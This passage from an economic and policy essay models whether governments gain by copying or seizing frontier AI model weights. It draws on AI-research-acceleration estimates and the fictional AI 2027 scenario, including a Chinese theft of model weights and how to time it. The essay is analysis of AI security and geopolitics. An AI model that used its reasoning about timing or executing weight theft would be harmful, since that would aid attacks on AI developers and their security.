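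American export rules briefly covered this problem. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mainly limited exports of AI chips. It also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so a closed model would no longer be controlled once an open-weight model overtook it.

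The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Sharma cites the reversal as a reason for developing countries to doubt that Washington is a reliable supplier. The Commerce Department could still restrict a single model without such a rule, as the June 2026 order against Fable 5 showed.

Even without a rule, a company has good reason to keep its newest weights at home. Users abroad can reach a model in the United States over the internet, usually with a delay of under a second. If the host country insists on a local copy, for instance because its laws require hospitals to store patient data there, the company can send an older model. The host could still seize it, but if a model's edge halves every six months, one that arrives a year late has only a quarter of its edge left.

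If the host objects to paying for second-best models, it could turn to Chinese open-weight models, which it can keep permanently. But Sharma argues that countries come to depend on a supplier because of its next release, not the weights they already have. Sharma also reports that Beijing has considered export controls on the weights of China's most advanced models. If China stopped publishing its best models, the free alternatives would fall further behind, and a stolen American model would be worth more to every state that couldn't buy one.

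## Would the argument survive if AI did most AI research?

So far, a copied model has only lost value as it aged. But AI models write code, run experiments and suggest research ideas, so the holder of a copy could use it to help build a better model. If that worked well enough, the holder would no longer need the company's next model, and the company would gain no leverage by withholding it.

AI developers already care about access to each other's models for this reason. jhallard mentions reports that staff at xAI, which makes the Grok models, used Claude for programming until Anthropic cut them off. If xAI had held a copy of Claude's weights, Anthropic could have denied it only later versions.

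### A copy that its holder can improve

Let *g* be the yearly rate at which the holder's own improvements restore the copy's edge. The edge then shrinks at the rate λ − *g* instead of λ. For any *g* up to λ, the state gains by taking a copy if:

*p* > *rC* + *qa*(λ − *g*)/(*r* + λ − *g*)

Since λ depends on how fast free models catch up, *g* equals λ when the copy improves as fast as the models from developers like Moonshot and Z.ai. The table uses the earlier assumptions of a six-month half-life, an edge *a* of 100, a withholding probability *q* of 0.5 and no upfront cost.

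| *g* | Half-life of the copy's edge | Threshold in ordinary times (*r* = 0.1) | Threshold in a crisis (*r* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Six months | 47 | 20 |
| 0.69 | One year | 44 | 13 |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 33 | 4 |
| 1.39 (equal to λ) | No decline | 0 | 0 |

In ordinary times, the bargain hardly changes if the holder improves its copy half as fast as the free models improve. The holder would have to reach about 94 per cent of the free models' pace to halve the threshold. With the burden of 30 used earlier, the state should keep paying even if *g* is 1.2, though only just. In a crisis, a modest ability to improve the copy matters more, and at *g* = λ only the upfront cost *C* can deter the state.

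The formula leaves out the cost of these improvements, although OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025. Suppose the state can keep its copy level with the frontier indefinitely after the companies cut it off, but must spend 40 a year to do so. With *q* at 0.5, the threshold is then 20 instead of zero.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the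 acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The 1.4 figure may matter more to a state because it can choose among several suppliers. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. A state that copied only the weights would lack that information too.

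In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A company that reports crossing such a threshold also tells every government that a copy of its model has become a useful research tool.

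*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, infers from METR's findings that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. One of the group's calculations puts the figure for May at 1.2. If the best free models in November helped researchers as much as Anthropic's had in May, a copy of Anthropic's November model would make its holder's research about 40 per cent faster than the free models would (1.7 divided by 1.2).

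This help depreciates as well. If the 40 per cent advantage shrank steadily to nothing over six months, the holder would make about five weeks of extra progress, on top of the months it saved by starting from a better model. That is a small gain for now, but if the copy tripled the pace of research at first, the same calculation would give six months of extra progress.

### The company speeds up too

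Automation helps the company at least as much as it helps the holder of an old copy. Suppose it doubles the pace of the whole field, so that λ rises from 1.39 to 2.77. If the holder can improve its copy at half the new pace, *g* is 1.39 and the edge still shrinks at a rate of 1.39, so the threshold is 47, the same as without automation.

Open-weight models might not keep up with the leading companies' models. A copy of a company's weights would then keep its edge over open-weight models for longer, but the models the company could withhold would be further ahead of the copy. Until late 2026, open-weight models were only a few months behind. But if everyone moves twice as fast, a four-month lag means about twice the difference in ability.

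In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that is good at research, from the leading American company, OpenBrain, in February 2027. OpenBrain has not released Agent-2 but uses it to make progress in algorithms three times as fast. The Chinese developers have a mix of chips that are hard to use together, and the stolen model helps them with this problem. Within a month or so, their chips run almost as efficiently as the American ones. A thief might therefore need less outside help to get a future model running than one of today's.

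By August, however, the Chinese project is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20. Its models make research 10 times as fast, while OpenBrain's make it 25 times as fast. China is two months behind, and the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink. At 25 times the normal pace, two months of research produces about four years of ordinary progress in algorithms.

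The scenario reflects a judgment made in April 2025 about what was plausible, and a different assumption about chips would have changed the result. But it shows how a country could steal a model that is excellent at AI research and still fall behind.

### Can a copy make up for a shortage of chips?

Developers need chips to train new models, run the AI systems that do the research, and test ideas in experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if a shortage of either holds back the work. A state with a copied model but few chips would be much better off if AI researchers and computing power were substitutes than if they were complements.

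Suppose testing an idea takes 1,000 chips for a day. A state with 10,000 chips can test ten ideas a day, whether its AI researchers suggest 20 or 20,000. Better researchers would choose more promising ideas, and they might find ways to test them on fewer chips. If they could keep doing this, the chip shortage would matter less and less.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two were substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a second model that accounted for the ever larger systems used in experiments near the frontier. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Because the data end in 2024, they are also weak evidence about research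 teams made up mostly of AI.

In *AI 2027*, the leading company has 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human by September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The copies speed up progress in algorithms only about 50-fold, because even this company has too few chips for their experiments.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. In their model, this happens if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms speeds up further improvement by more than 1 per cent. This speed-up is the sum of two effects. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable models, which help with the research.

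Suppose the first effect is 0.5 per cent. If the same 1 per cent improvement makes models 0.8 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability adds 0.5 per cent to the rate of discovery, the second effect is 0.4 per cent (0.8 times 0.5). The total is 0.9 per cent, so algorithms would keep improving, but at a declining percentage rate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9 per cent, and they think it has been rising. While it stays below 15 per cent, a state with a copy and a fixed number of chips and researchers should expect its progress to slow down, so holding *g* constant in the formula overstates how fast that state would progress. If the gain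 passes 15 per cent, *g* could rise by itself, but rivals with more chips would accelerate too.

Other researchers are more confident that progress could accelerate once AI does all the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a study by Ho and Whitfill that estimated the returns to research in three subfields of AI. The study's central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, where anything above 1 means that the growing supply of AI researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. But the paper also describes the evidence on computing power as mixed and says the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models.

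A holder would need training data as well. jhallard points out that customers steadily supply a company with corrections, preferences and unusual requests, which it uses to train the next model. A government has its own data, some of it secret, but a copy running in one military laboratory would produce far less feedback than millions of users do.

### The leverage of staff

A company's best protection against coercion is that its researchers can leave. In a blog post, jhallard expects this protection to weaken as companies automate their work, and calls this "the shrinking leverage window". Support, operations and finance jobs would go first, followed by software engineering. Nobody knows whether AI will also replace the core researchers. The last 50 people at a company might keep their leverage indefinitely if nobody can replicate their judgment.

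The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps explain why a few people could matter so much. It divides research into tasks that all contribute to the result, and AI takes over more of them as technology improves. If humans must still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast as before, and any delay in the human part delays everything. A state without people who can do that part would get much less from its copy of the weights than the company gets from the original.

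If AI takes over those tasks too, power inside the company moves from the researchers to its executives. jhallard compares a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee automated research. A government has little hold over the researchers, but it can threaten executives with personal liability or replace them through the board. Governments have managed defence contractors that way for decades.

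In the formula, this removes a drawback of coercion. With *q* at 0.1, the threshold rose from 9 to 27 when pressure from the state made the company's later models less valuable. If resignations no longer slowed the company down, the threshold would fall back to 9. *AI 2027* describes a similar change: the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and some staff lose their jobs, but by then so much of the work is automated that losing them does the company little harm.

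A government that foresees this may wait, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience". In a few years it might be able to take control without driving away the people who keep the company at the frontier. jhallard doubts that politicians will be that patient, and a government that expects an emergency has little reason to wait. A company that expects its leverage to shrink should try to get the limits it cares about into law while its researchers can still threaten to leave.

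Automating research may also make controlling the company more attractive to a state than copying its weights, because the chips, data and research tools that a copy lacks become more important relative to staff. In *AI 2027*, American officials have a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect severe political and legal problems if the owners resist. The Act no longer lets the president requisition property, so a real plan would probably have to rely on the Act's allocation power.

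### The last-period problem

The promise of later models restrains a state only if those models will matter. If two sides know that a deal will be their last, neither has a reason to keep it for the sake of future business. Both can foresee this, so they have less reason to keep the deal before it, and cooperation may break down long before the last deal. Game theorists call this the last-period problem.

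Suppose a government and an AI company both expect one coming model to be decisive, meaning that whoever has it will never need a later model from anyone else. A copy of that model would keep its advantage permanently, as when *g* equals λ, so the company could not deter the government by threatening to withhold the next model.

The company would have less reason to cooperate too. It might keep the decisive model for its own research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, and give up the revenue from selling it. The government could no longer pressure the company by delaying the launch, because the company would not be planning one. Officials might not know the model existed. If they suspected the company would hide it, they would have a reason to take control early.

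Uncertainty about the date makes the problem less severe. Suppose that a decisive model could arrive at any time, with an average wait of two years, and that earlier cooperation will make no difference to the state after it arrives. This is equivalent to adding 0.5 to the discount rate in the formula, which lowers the threshold from 47 to 35. If the average wait is one year, the threshold is 28.

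The company's position is much stronger if it can promise the decisive model only to states that have cooperated. Until the model exists, that promise is worth more than any ordinary supply contract. The state's best response is then to cooperate until it gets access and copy the model immediately afterward.

A foreign thief has a similar timing problem. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders think they may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, because the company will detect the theft and improve its security. They have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model. If a theft now has an even chance of success, waiting for a model worth three times as much is better unless the chance of success falls below one in six. China waits for Agent-2. OpenBrain then closes many of its fast connections, so that copying the next model would take more than three months.

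### How close is a decisive model?

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported a unanimous view that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The paper also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It warned that if a superhuman researcher came soon, China would probably be able to steal the methods for training it and might be able to steal the weights.

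Lifland and colleagues had changed their minds quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Their new calculations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. METR's report was their most important evidence, so the wide range in its estimate makes their forecast uncertain too. They published in a hurry and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

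Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has a mixed record. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. But by their reading of METR's report, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

A copy of a superhuman AI researcher would come closest to being decisive for a government that already had enormous data centres or could take control of them. A state with few chips could fall behind even with a copy, as China does in *AI 2027*, and would still want later models from somebody else.

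Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They take automated AI research seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

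These results are compatible with METR's, since much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. AI could be doubling the pace of progress on such tasks while humans still choose the research questions and judge the results. In that case, the company's staff would keep much of their leverage, and a state would still need the next model.

The argument about slow organisations applies better to some government uses than to others. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace one AI supplier, so a ministry might need years to reorganise its work around a much better model. A small team that breaks into foreign networks could benefit from that model within days. If a government mainly wants AI for such a team, slow change in its other departments is no reason to expect that later models will always matter.

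A company and a government may also disagree about which forecast is right. If Anthropic's executives expected many more generations of useful models, they might calculate a threshold of 47 and impose a burden of 40. Officials who expected a decisive model to arrive after a year on average would calculate a threshold of 28 and take the copy, because the burden would exceed that threshold.
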